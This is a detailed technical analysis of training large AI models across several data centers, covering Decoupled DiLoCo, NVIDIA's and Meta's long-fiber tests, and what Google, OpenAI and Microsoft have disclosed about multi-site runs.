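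Google tested these parts with eight learners on two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest learners naturally ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added more variation. When the syncer waited for all eight, goodput (the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps) was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%. The method seems to depend heavily on that short wait, at least when learners run at different speeds.

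### How little bandwidth it needs

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports that the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism needs 198. Both numbers come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one second of computing per step.

The lower figure is easy to check. At 16 bits per weight, the model is 80 gigabits, and one of its 24 fragments is 3.3 gigabits. Sending a fragment every second therefore takes 3.3 gigabits per second, which matches the simulation. Compression to 4 bits accounts for the rest of the reduction. Google found that 4-bit compression hardly affected a 2-billion-parameter model, while 2-bit compression raised its loss by 32%, so there isn't much more to gain from simple compression.

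At the scale of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, one twenty-fourth of the model is 48 terabits. Sending that much every 4.8 seconds without compression would take 10 terabits per second, about a fifth of what one fiber pair carries. Epoch AI's plan called for 120 pairs. Links this ordinary would also be a problem for legal definitions based on the speed of connections between chips.

Google has also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The learners trained about as fast as they did in one data center, because each exchange finished within a single step and chips computed throughout. Google says the system was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison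 "somewhat contrived", since nobody would run data parallelism over such links without first arranging more bandwidth. The paper reports only speeds for this run, with no benchmark scores, so it is good evidence that the network was fast enough but not evidence of the model's quality.

The evidence on quality comes from other experiments. The announcement gives an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for conventional data-parallel training. In the paper's most extensive comparison, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8% on text and 58.8% on vision with Decoupled DiLoCo, against 70.1% and 58.7% with data parallelism. In shorter runs, data parallelism was ahead on vision by 0.6 points at 2 billion parameters, 2.1 at 5 billion and 0.9 at 9 billion, while the two methods scored almost equally on text at the two larger sizes. More data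 seems to help Decoupled DiLoCo, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens did better with it than with data parallelism on both text and vision.

Benchmarks like these can miss a small loss of quality. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored 35.4% on a set of math problems if its pretraining had run without hardware failures and 28.7% if it had run with them. The conventionally trained model scored 23.8%, but this gap isn't good evidence that DiLoCo improves math ability. When scores vary this much, a 0.3-point difference in an average can't show either a loss or a gain in quality.

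### Goodput with a million simulated chips

The announcement's other headline comparison is a goodput of 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo against 27% for data parallelism. These figures also come from a simulation, in which 1.2 million chips each fail once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds across all of them.

The 27% baseline is a system that can't continue with fewer chips after a failure. In 2025, Google described a better system for its Gemini models, which drops the affected chips and continues with the rest. With that ability, the baseline reaches 58%. Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage is also smaller in smaller clusters. With 150,000 chips, its goodput is 98%, compared with 88% for data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips.

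| Simulated chips | Data parallelism that can't shrink | Data parallelism that can shrink | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Google's team trained real models under these conditions, but on roughly a thousand physical chips. For each simulated failure, the software reduced the batch in proportion to the simulated hardware loss. This is a reasonable way to test how failures affect learning, but it can't show how the software and network would behave with a million real chips.

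Goodput improves because the chips are divided into independent groups, which can be at the same site or different ones. Eight learners with 150,000 chips each have the same goodput as one system of 150,000 chips. A developer could therefore adopt the method on a single campus just to contain failures, and the resulting software would also work between distant campuses. The method would also help with planned power cuts, since a site that lost power for a few hours could drop out and rejoin without stopping the others.

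### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to split across data centers than pretraining, because generating answers to be graded, often several per problem, takes more chip time than computing the updates. The chips that generate the answers need only a copy of the weights and a supply of problems, and they send back text.

An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per weight, take up 64 gigabytes and would take about nine minutes to send at one gigabit per second. The chips don't need to wait for new weights, because they can keep generating answers with a slightly old version of the model. Epoch AI reports that the version in use is often two to five updates behind.

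The company Prime Intellect did this in its INTELLECT-2 project. It used more than 800 nodes to produce answers for further training QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The nodes that produced answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. One reason was that Prime Intellect discarded groups of equally good answers, because the model learns nothing from them, and therefore needed more answers for each update. A monitor who found only the nodes doing the updates would have counted a fifth of the computing.

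If the model is large, sending the updates still requires fast connections. Spreading out the work is also not always attractive, even when it is possible. Prime Intellect used a centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

### Training over the public internet

Volunteer projects and small companies hope to pool chips that no single owner could assemble, as INTELLECT-2 did with its nodes, but on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing used in the largest such training runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. But the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used only 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the frontier at the time. If both trends continued, internet training runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

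Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent training across sites that synchronize rarely. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained with a fairly simple form of DiLoCo. Its nodes merged their weights every 100 steps and compressed the numbers they exchanged to 8 bits. They trained for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging weights. Overlapping the exchange with training could recover much of that time, and stronger compression would allow a larger model. Covenant AI, another company, has used a related method to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

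Getting enough chips is the harder problem. Covenant AI's network, the largest active one that Epoch AI found, had about 1/300 of the training capacity of Microsoft's Atlanta site. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to train a model of roughly GPT-4's generation in a hundred days. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent, because its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, as much money as a gigawatt AI site would require. But they bought it to earn bitcoins, and a training project would need to offer a comparable reward.

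From such comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training runs might grow by a further factor of 50 to 5,000, which it says would allow the present pace to last three to six years. That seems too long, because at the present pace of 20-fold per year, even growth by a factor of 5,000 would take less than three years. Frontier training would grow almost 100-fold in the same period, so the internet projects would still have only about a twentieth of its computing. Correcting the estimate therefore strengthens Epoch AI's case that they will remain behind this decade. The inefficiency of using many nodes also strengthens it, since each unit of computing would accomplish less than it does in one data center. The companies that can afford frontier training have little reason to accept that inefficiency when they can build efficient data centers and connect them with their own fiber.

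### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

Google's most compute-intensive quality comparison used the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations. Llama 3.1 took over a thousand times as many, and Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would take 1.6 million times as many.

Charles and colleagues found that the penalty for eight copies fell with every increase in model size they tested, and their predictions held at 10 billion parameters. Google's later results with eight learners suggest the same trend, including for small mixture-of-experts models. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues conjectured that larger models have less interference when researchers average their weights, which may explain the trend.

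But the Google studies share several authors, and outsiders have had mixed results. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested a variant that did worse than data parallelism during pretraining, and later training did not close the gap. Google's researchers take this as a sign that getting pretraining right is important, and it also suggests that doing so is difficult, even with a small model.

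The case for dozens of sites is much weaker than the case for a few. Google's team found that the outer gradients from different learners point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging them mostly cancels them out, so with 16 learners the average is only about a quarter as long as each original. The team corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, the correction raised the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6, but the score with eight learners was 37.6. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* suggests that larger models and more data would reduce the remaining gap. They may, but the paper's tests with 16 learners used a small model and only 26 billion tokens.

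A developer with good fiber between its sites has little reason to test infrequent synchronization on its most expensive run. It could measure the penalty only by training the same model twice, and Meta, for one, prefers methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged. A developer that has no fast links between its sites, or doesn't want anyone to notice it buying them, might well accept the penalty, even if eight sites need 40% more computing than one.

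## Tests of step-by-step synchronization over long fiber

A developer with fast fiber between its sites can synchronize the copies of its model at every step and accept the time the chips lose to waiting. In 2025 NVIDIA measured that loss at about 4% for 3,072 chips in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Meta has trained on more than 100,000 chips this way, but only in buildings fairly close together. Neither company has published a measurement for so many chips over so long a distance.

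### NVIDIA's 1,000-kilometer test

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a dense model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one Oracle data center in Chicago, and then on the same number of chips split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The split system ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. Its chips worked at 49% of their theoretical maximum, down from 51% at the single site.

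NVIDIA kept the loss small mainly by changing how the chips combine their gradients. In a hierarchical all-reduce, the chips in each data center first add up their own gradients, leaving each chip with the local total for one slice of the model. Each chip then exchanges its total with a counterpart in the other city, and the chips within each data center share the combined totals. Only one gradient's worth of data has to cross the long link in each direction, however many copies of the model a site holds.

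The software also split this data into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing or communicating locally. Each site kept a full copy of the optimizer state, so the sites never had to exchange it.

NVIDIA doesn't give the batch size, the type of chip or the bandwidth of the link, all of which affect how well the result applies to other training runs. If the chips were H100s and the batch was 16 million tokens, as for Llama 3.1, a step would take about 21 seconds at one site and 22 at two. The difference, about 0.9 seconds, would be longer than 40 round trips between the cities, so the delay of a single exchange couldn't explain it.

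A 22-second step also leaves plenty of time to send a gradient. At two bytes per weight, a quarter of a terabit per second would be enough. With 30 times as many chips and the same batch, a step would take only 0.7 seconds. The link would need 30 times the bandwidth, and if the system still lost 0.9 seconds per step, training would take more than twice as long as it would without that loss. A developer with that many chips would probably use a larger model and larger batches, which lengthen the step, but 96% efficiency at 3,072 chips still doesn't imply the same efficiency at 100,000.

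### A much gloomier simulation

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100s in two data centers. At 1,000 kilometers, training took 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometers. They concluded that the best distance between sites is 10 to 100 kilometers. (They work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and the paper recommends hollow-core fiber, a type that carries signals about 50% faster.)

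The simulated sites ran a separate exchange for each layer of the model. In a smaller version with 256 chips, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap between computing and communication by at most 0.66%, so the chips were mostly waiting for signals to arrive. Real training software can bundle the gradients of several layers into one message, so the chips wait less often. Papavasileiou and colleagues leave bundling for future work.

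The 26-fold slowdown for H100s also looks wrong. In the same simulation, A100 chips, which are about a third as fast, slow down only fourfold at 1,000 kilometers. Both types of chip hide nearly all their communication at the shortest distance, so the H100s start out about three times as fast. After a 26-fold slowdown, they would take about twice as long per step as the A100s, yet the paper states that H100 clusters still finish each step sooner. NVIDIA's measurement is much better evidence, though faster chips probably do make the delay from distance harder to hide, as in the simulation.

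### Meta's runs across buildings

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta built for Llama 4, which links more than 100,000 chips in several nearby buildings. The top-level switches in each building connect directly to those in every other building. Together, the chips can send data 2.8 times as fast as these links can carry it. In the network for Llama 3, the ratio was 7 even between zones of the same building. A message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, because it passes through more switches and longer cables.

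Li and colleagues report that only 11.3% of the traffic in production crosses between buildings, since tensor and expert parallelism are kept inside a zone to limit it. The 99th-percentile latency, which only the slowest 1% of messages exceed, is 40 microseconds within a building and 85 between buildings. Switches mark fewer than one in 10,000 packets traveling between buildings as having met congestion. Meta has run jobs on 100,000 chips in this arrangement since it trained Llama 4. Li and colleagues describe the utilization as high but don't give a number or a comparison with one building.

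These runs are good evidence that the software can coordinate 100,000 chips in separate buildings, but weak evidence about how far apart the buildings can be. Light could travel 17 kilometers through fiber in 85 microseconds, but switching takes up some of that time, so the buildings must be less than 17 kilometers apart. An outside observer might count some of the buildings as one site.

### What Meta tested on long fiber

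To study longer distances, Li and colleagues built a testbed of several H100 clusters, connected through optical equipment and spools holding up to 500 kilometers of fiber. They could restrict the bandwidth by switching off links. Two of the clusters had 48 links between them, and leaving only four on gave a ratio of 1:16, worse than any in Meta's production network.

However, the researchers did not train any model over the 500 kilometers of fiber and used the long spools only to time individual exchanges among up to 16 chips. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters on 128 of the testbed's chips, with the clusters 10 kilometers apart in the final comparison. They trained a 17-billion-parameter dense model on 64 chips in a different cluster, where software imitated separate buildings by limiting bandwidth. The results for 100,000 chips and the results on how distance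 affects how long a training step takes come from a simulator that Meta also uses to plan its networks.

The timed exchanges took longer in direct proportion to distance, with one exception. Large all-reduce operations needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometers.

Message size made a big difference. On a 400-gigabit-per-second connection over 500 kilometers, a signal takes 2.5 milliseconds to arrive. An 8-megabyte message takes 0.16 milliseconds to send, so a chip that waits for each message to arrive before sending the next uses about 6% of the connection's capacity. With 2-gigabyte messages, which take 40 milliseconds to send, the chip uses 94%. This is why bundling gradients helps so much, and why a simulation that sends each layer separately shows such a large slowdown with distance.

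### Data or pipeline parallelism between sites

Developers can put different copies of the model in different buildings (data parallelism) or different layers of the same copy (pipeline parallelism). Li and colleagues compare them by how much data has to cross. With pipeline parallelism, the amount for each small portion of text, each time it moves between stages, is roughly

2 × (H ÷ TP) × (S ÷ CP) × m

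H is how many numbers represent each token between layers, S is the number of tokens in a sequence, and m is the number of sequences in each portion of text. TP and CP are the numbers of chips that share the work through tensor parallelism and context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips. The 2 appears to account for both activations going forward and gradients coming back. The transfer repeats for every portion of text and every chunk of layers.

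With data parallelism, the amount per layer in a dense model is roughly

(4 × H² + 3 × H × F) ÷ TP

where F is the width of the layer's feed-forward part. For a mixture-of-experts model it is

(4 × H² + 3 × H × Fₑ × E ÷ EP) ÷ TP

where E is the number of experts, Fₑ is the width of each one, and EP is the number of chips that share them. The chips exchange this once per step to combine gradients, and in Meta's version once more to collect weights.

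In the two formulas, doubling the batch doubles the pipeline traffic without changing the data-parallel traffic. Doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the data-parallel traffic and doesn't affect the pipeline traffic.

If Llama 3.1 were trained across two buildings, data parallelism with a hierarchical all-reduce would send 405 billion numbers in each direction, or 810 billion in all. Pipeline parallelism would send 2 × 16,384 numbers per token for each crossing between the buildings, or about 520 billion per crossing for a batch of 16 million tokens. It would therefore send less than data parallelism if the pipeline crossed between the buildings only once.

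But Meta's production schedule assigns layers to the stages one at a time, in rotation, to keep more of the stages busy. With Llama's 16 stages, eight in each building, the text would cross between the buildings 15 times. The pipeline would then send almost 8 trillion numbers, about ten times as many as data parallelism.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it represents each token with only 7,168 numbers. Data parallelism would send 1.3 trillion numbers per step, while the pipeline would send 230 billion each time the text crossed the fiber. The pipeline would send less in total if the text crossed five times or fewer.

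Meta's experiments fit this pattern. For the 17-billion-parameter dense model, data parallelism and the pipeline performed about equally until the ratio reached 1:4. Beyond that, data parallelism did better, with a 28% speedup at 1:16. For the mixture-of-experts model, the pipeline did better beyond 1:4, with a 49% speedup at 1:16 when the model had 128 experts.

Both timing and data volume contribute to the difference. With data parallelism, only the first layer's exchange has no computation to overlap with, while a pipeline stage has to wait whenever data arrives late. The layers of a mixture-of-experts model take longer to compute, which gives the pipeline more time to transfer data during computation.

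Using data parallelism for dense models is therefore only a rule of thumb, because the best choice also depends on batch size. When the researchers cut the dense model's batch from 176 sequences to 88, data parallelism was no longer faster, and with still smaller batches pipeline parallelism was faster. *CrossPipe* (2025) concludes that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible approach between data centers, which may well be true for many combinations of model and batch size.

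Other researchers have tested pipelines over real optical networks. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) demonstrated one on Huawei's Ascend chips and reduced the share of time the chips sat idle by up to 79%. China Telecom trained a 175-billion-parameter model over 120 kilometers with both kinds of parallelism at more than 95% of the efficiency of centralized training, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. The company also found that the failure of an 800-gigabit channel reduced computing efficiency by more than 40%, which suggests that the link had little spare capacity.

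NVIDIA achieved the best long-distance result with a dense model, using data parallelism between the sites. Large mixture-of-experts models would be a harder test, and developers such as DeepSeek now use that design for their largest models.

### What distance adds to a step

Li and colleagues simulated a dense model on 100,000 chips and increased the one-way delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1,000, equivalent to moving the buildings from 10 kilometers apart to 200. The table shows how much longer each step took.

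| Simulated network | Data parallelism between buildings | Pipeline parallelism between buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No lost packets | +7% | +10% |
| 0.02% of packets lost | +30% | +93% |

Lost packets slow training far more than the delay alone does. Under the standard protocol for this kind of network, the sender takes a full round trip to learn of a loss, then has to resend the lost packet and everything it sent afterward. Pipelines slow down more because chips have to wait for so many of their transfers. Meta's cross-region links lose packets at more than 20 times the rate of links within a building, although the paper doesn't give the actual rates.

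Reducing bandwidth had a smaller effect in these simulations. Even with four times Meta's usual oversubscription, the pipeline was at most 6.6% slower than data parallelism for the dense model. But the results can depend heavily on the setup. In another simulation, the 1,024 chips in each data-parallel group exchanged gradients in one large ring, so every message carried only a small piece of the gradient, and each step needed 62 exchanges. Step times then rose steeply at a latency of 1,000 microseconds. A hierarchical exchange avoids much of this slowdown, and on the testbed it sped up training of the dense model by 7% at a ratio of 1:16.

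Ordinary network hardware can also run into limits that don't matter inside a building. "Packet spraying" spreads each stream of data over many paths, and the network adapter has to keep track of every packet that hasn't yet arrived. One NVIDIA adapter can track 512 packets, or 2 megabytes, per connection. With a delay of 1,000 microseconds, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second. Engineers who know about the problem can open more connections or choose fixed paths.

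*Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of lost packets. Gradients from the distant site can reach a switch just as the local chips send a burst of data to the model's experts. The local burst has priority, so the switch runs out of memory and drops the distant packets. The sender is too far away to react in time. In a simulation of two sites with a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds, one transfer lost about 91% of its packets and took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8.

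Their remedy is to store these packets near their destination until the burst is over. In simulated training, this reduced the time per step by up to about 5%. Several of the researchers work at NVIDIA, which sells the hardware they used for a prototype, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefit. Even severe losses in one transfer may therefore add only a few percent to training time if most of the communication happens in the background.

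None of these simulations included a delay as long as the one in NVIDIA's test with real data centers. The longest delay Meta simulated was 2 milliseconds, for a single distant building, while the one-way delay between NVIDIA's sites in Chicago and Ashburn was about 10 milliseconds.

### Meta's headline speedups

The abstract of Meta's paper reports speedups of up to 64.62% and 37.59% from ScaleAcross Explorer, the software the paper is named after. Engineers enter a description of the model, the batch size, the chips and the network. The software samples ways to divide up the work, of which there can be trillions, estimates the step time for each sample, and returns the one with the shortest estimate.

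Both figures are measured reductions in step time, so 64.62% means that training ran 2.83 times as fast. That reduction was for the 17-billion-parameter dense model on 64 chips, with very little bandwidth between the imitation buildings, compared with the settings Meta's engineers use in production. Those settings use data parallelism between buildings, but the software chose a pipeline in this test because the batch was small. The 37.59% reduction was for the mixture-of-experts model on 128 chips, compared with Sailor, an earlier program of the same kind.

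In simulations of 100,000 chips, the software's settings outperformed the production settings by 1.04% to 8.10%. Like Meta's engineers, the software placed data parallelism between buildings, and its gain came mainly from using fewer pipeline stages. I don't expect a gain anywhere near 64% at full scale, because Meta's engineers had already tuned the large run by hand.

### Vendor tests

Companies that sell equipment for linking data centers have published their own tests. These mostly show that a product works and provide little evidence about training at scale.

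NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* reports up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of ordinary Ethernet between sites 10 kilometers apart. The test measured the network and did not include a training run.

DriveNets, a networking company, connected two data centers 83 kilometers apart for the cloud provider WhiteFiber, with 136 terabits per second of bandwidth and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Haim, a marketing director at DriveNets, writes in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that training throughput "stayed close to same-site levels", even with the most communication-heavy kind of parallelism, but gives no throughput figures. According to a DriveNets press release (2026), the comparison used one rack of chips at each site. The link could serve 340 chips sending at 400 gigabits per second each, far more than two such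 racks would hold, so the test put little strain on it.

The vendors also disagree about how to prevent lost packets. DriveNets uses switches with large memories that can absorb bursts of traffic, while NVIDIA argues that such switches add unpredictable delays. Meta uses large-memory switches in its 100,000-chip network and reports stable training.

### Why Meta keeps the results unchanged

Li and colleagues considered only "lossless" methods, which are mathematically equivalent to training in a single cluster. Moving the pipeline from one set of links to another changes how long a step takes but not the resulting weights, apart from rounding. So they left out DiLoCo and similar methods, which do change the weights.

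Their stated reason is that they don't want to interfere with the machine learning team, which has to tune the model and debug the training. When a model stops improving halfway through an expensive run, the cause could be bad data, a poor learning rate or a faulty chip. If the sites also merge their weights in an unusual way, that is another possible cause to check, and comparisons with earlier runs become less useful. With lossless methods, the network engineers can rearrange the work without worrying about whether the changes will make the model worse.

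*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) describes a small model trained with a version of DiLoCo on three supercomputers that merged their weights every 1,000 steps. Communication added only 6% to the training time, but the model's perplexity was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for centralized training, a far larger gap than Google found in its experiments. The sites used different hardware and sometimes dropped out, so rare merging may not be the only cause. Meta wants to spare its researchers the work of figuring out which cause matters in cases like this.

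Lossless training still leaves some questions about model quality. ScaleAcross Explorer takes the batch size as given, but a developer who enlarges the batch to hide communication time changes the training.

For two sites, the two approaches may be about equally efficient. NVIDIA lost about 4% of its training speed by synchronizing at every step. Charles and colleagues found a small penalty for DiLoCo with two copies of the model, which would take roughly 7% more computing to make up. These figures come from very different setups, so the small difference between them isn't a good reason to prefer either approach. With eight copies, DiLoCo's penalty is much larger, and synchronizing at every step looks better if the fiber is available.

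Failures could lead Meta to reconsider synchronous training before bandwidth limits do, given how much time this kind of training lost to failures in Google's largest simulations. Li and colleagues expect future models to need millions of chips, and they plan to consider alternatives to synchronous training once these methods are ready for production.

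## What developers have disclosed about their own multi-site runs

Google has reported pretraining two generations of its Gemini models on chips in several data centers at once, and OpenAI has said that GPT-4.5 needed more chips than one cluster held. Neither company disclosed the distances involved. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. In its announcements, it describes them as one machine for training AI but doesn't name a model trained on both. Frontier pretraining has therefore extended beyond a single building, and for at least one model beyond a single site. It is still unclear whether it has spanned regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

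A company that says it trains "across data centers" may mean that chips in two states update one model synchronously. It may also mean that one site pretrains a model while another generates answers for reinforcement learning, that the two data centers are next to each other, or only that the network could support such a run. It helps to ask whether a claim describes one training run, whether that run was pretraining, how far apart the sites were, and whether the company has trained this way or only could.

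### Google

Google has made the clearest disclosures. *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models, describes training the largest one, Gemini Ultra, on TPU chips in "multiple datacenters". The chips worked in groups of 4,096, which Google calls SuperPods. Google divided the model among the chips inside each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, so the data centers mainly had to exchange gradients, which they did synchronously.

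"Datacenter" can mean one building on a larger campus, so this wording alone would also fit a single site. Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, is more specific in DCD's trade press article *Training Gemini*. He said that Google trained Ultra "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but wouldn't give the number of sites.

Kurian said Google spread out the run to assemble a larger cluster than the space and power in one place allowed, and to limit the damage from a power failure at one site. The second reason makes sense even for synchronous training, because the surviving sites would still have complete copies of the model. Google's software could restore the run from an intact copy in memory, so the run would lose time but little progress.

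Google needed more than one SuperPod. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that each could perform at most 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At half that speed, a single SuperPod would have taken more than two years to train a model like Llama 3.1.

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reports that Google again used synchronous data parallelism between pods in multiple data centers, this time with pods of 8,960 newer chips. The report compares the software with earlier "pre-training infrastructure" and gives statistics for "this run", which indicates that the pods were working on a single pretraining run. It doesn't give the number of pods, the number of data centers or the distance between them.

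The statistics are mostly about failures. Faulty hardware interrupted the run several times an hour. With Google's older software, each interruption would have delayed the run by ten minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. The newer software dropped the affected group of chips, lost only tens of seconds, and continued at about 97% of full speed until the group recovered. Overall, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing.

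Jouppi and colleagues report this as a goodput of 93%, compared with 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. They define goodput relative to the system's normal speed, which would already include any loss from long links slowing every step, so the drop isn't evidence that distance slowed the training. The 93% also includes the roughly 4.5% of computed steps that were replays or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model. Google threw that work away, and excluding it lowers the useful share to about 89%.

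In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, identified two regions where Google has several large AI campuses, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. In the latter, three campuses are about 15 miles (24 kilometers) from each other and a fourth is about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away, and Google was upgrading the fiber between them. The most natural guess seems to be that Google trained Gemini within one of these regions, though Patel and colleagues don't say where Gemini Ultra's chips were. If so, the shorter distances would have made its problem much easier than NVIDIA's between Chicago and Virginia.

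They also expected developers to move away from synchronous training as runs grew. Google's 2025 report shows no sign of that shift in Gemini 2.5, although its researchers were developing DiLoCo at the time.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less about newer Gemini models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists only the type of chip and two pieces of software, JAX and Pathways. Pathways also coordinated the chips for Gemini 2.5, using a single program that tracked the whole run. The use of Pathways for Gemini 3 Pro is compatible with a multi-site run but isn't evidence of one. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues still used Gemini 2.5 as their example of training in several data centers.

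Google has meanwhile advertised much larger systems. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can connect 134,000 of its latest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. A million chips would need at least eight data centers of that size. For NVIDIA chips, the limits are 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across sites, which would fill twelve data centers. The announcement was a product launch for chips that customers couldn't yet rent. It describes what the network can do, but doesn't mention a training run of that size or how far apart the sites can be.

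A technical post from Google Cloud uses the word "cluster" inconsistently. It describes scaling training "beyond a single cluster", and in the next sentence puts more than a million chips "in a single training cluster". Readers have to keep this ambiguity in mind whenever a developer uses the word.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main disclosure is that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a discussion the company published in 2025, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that the computing power the model needed was not available in one cluster. "We had to go to multicluster training," he said. This was a single pretraining run, and OpenAI completed it. Tootoonchian's statement doesn't indicate whether the clusters were in neighboring buildings or in different states. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses GPT-4.5 as its example of a run with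 many locations, which is more than he said.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper that OpenAI co-wrote, mentions large synchronous jobs that fill most of a data center or several data centers "in the same grid". Data centers on the same grid can be far apart, since the grid that serves most of the eastern United States includes both Wisconsin and Georgia.

GPT-4.5 was evidently hard to train this way. Tootoonchian said OpenAI had to change how its software managed the state of the run, and that its systems were at the edge of what the team could keep up with. For a run ten times larger, the priority would be fault tolerance, and Tootoonchian wanted the network to handle its own failures without involving the training software.

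A year later, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, described a network that does this. Tootoonchian is a co-author. In this design, each chip's connection splits into four or eight smaller ones, each leading to a separate parallel network. This lets a switch serve many more connections, so two layers of switches are enough to link 131,072 chips. The network adapter spreads each transfer over a hundred or more paths and stops using any path that loses a packet.

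The paper reports on two pretraining jobs. One used 50,000 chips in a single cluster. When a faulty optical part briefly cut connections to three of the job's servers, the entire job ran about 25% slower for a minute, then recovered. The other job used 75,000 chips and continued through four switch reboots. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) mentions four such reboots during the training of "a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and Codex", presumably the same job.

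OpenAI therefore still does some of its largest pretraining in single clusters. The paper doesn't identify the cluster used for the 75,000-chip job, but the job would fill less than 60% of one network of the kind the paper describes. If the chips were GB200s, which OpenAI uses in its largest NVIDIA systems, they would need about 200 megawatts. That is a mid-sized site by 2026 standards, so OpenAI would not have needed power from another site.

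The paper has little bearing on training across long distances. In one of the clusters, a small message takes 5 to 6.5 microseconds to travel between chips. Light takes at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel through fiber from Wisconsin to Atlanta, more than 800 times as long. The network can bypass a broken path within tens of microseconds, but a sender in Wisconsin would need at least 11 milliseconds to learn that a packet hadn't reached Atlanta. The paper does mention in one sentence that OpenAI and Microsoft use an extension of the addressing scheme to forward data between clusters, but it gives no indication of whether this traffic is for pretraining.

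### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has made the boldest claims about the distance between sites. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and a dedicated fiber network connects it to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The company published two descriptions of the system that differ somewhat on the network's purpose.

In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager for the company's cloud infrastructure, describes one complex job running on millions of pieces of hardware, with "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, then describes synchronous training. A reader could easily conclude from the two descriptions that Microsoft was already training a model this way across both states.

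Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, by Scott Guthrie, describes a more flexible system. The network connects the new sites to older supercomputers and Microsoft's other data centers, allows "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads," and keeps more of the company's chips busy. Guthrie writes that training has changed from one large job into several kinds of work, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data. One site could pretrain a model while another produced data for it, and both would be "supporting that one job" in a loose sense.

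Guthrie also has single large jobs in mind, since the post cites their growth beyond the power and space of one facility as the reason for building the network. A company that can move many jobs among its sites may also run one job across all of them. But running separate jobs at different sites requires far less from the network, and it would justify much of the investment even if no pretraining run ever spanned sites in different states.

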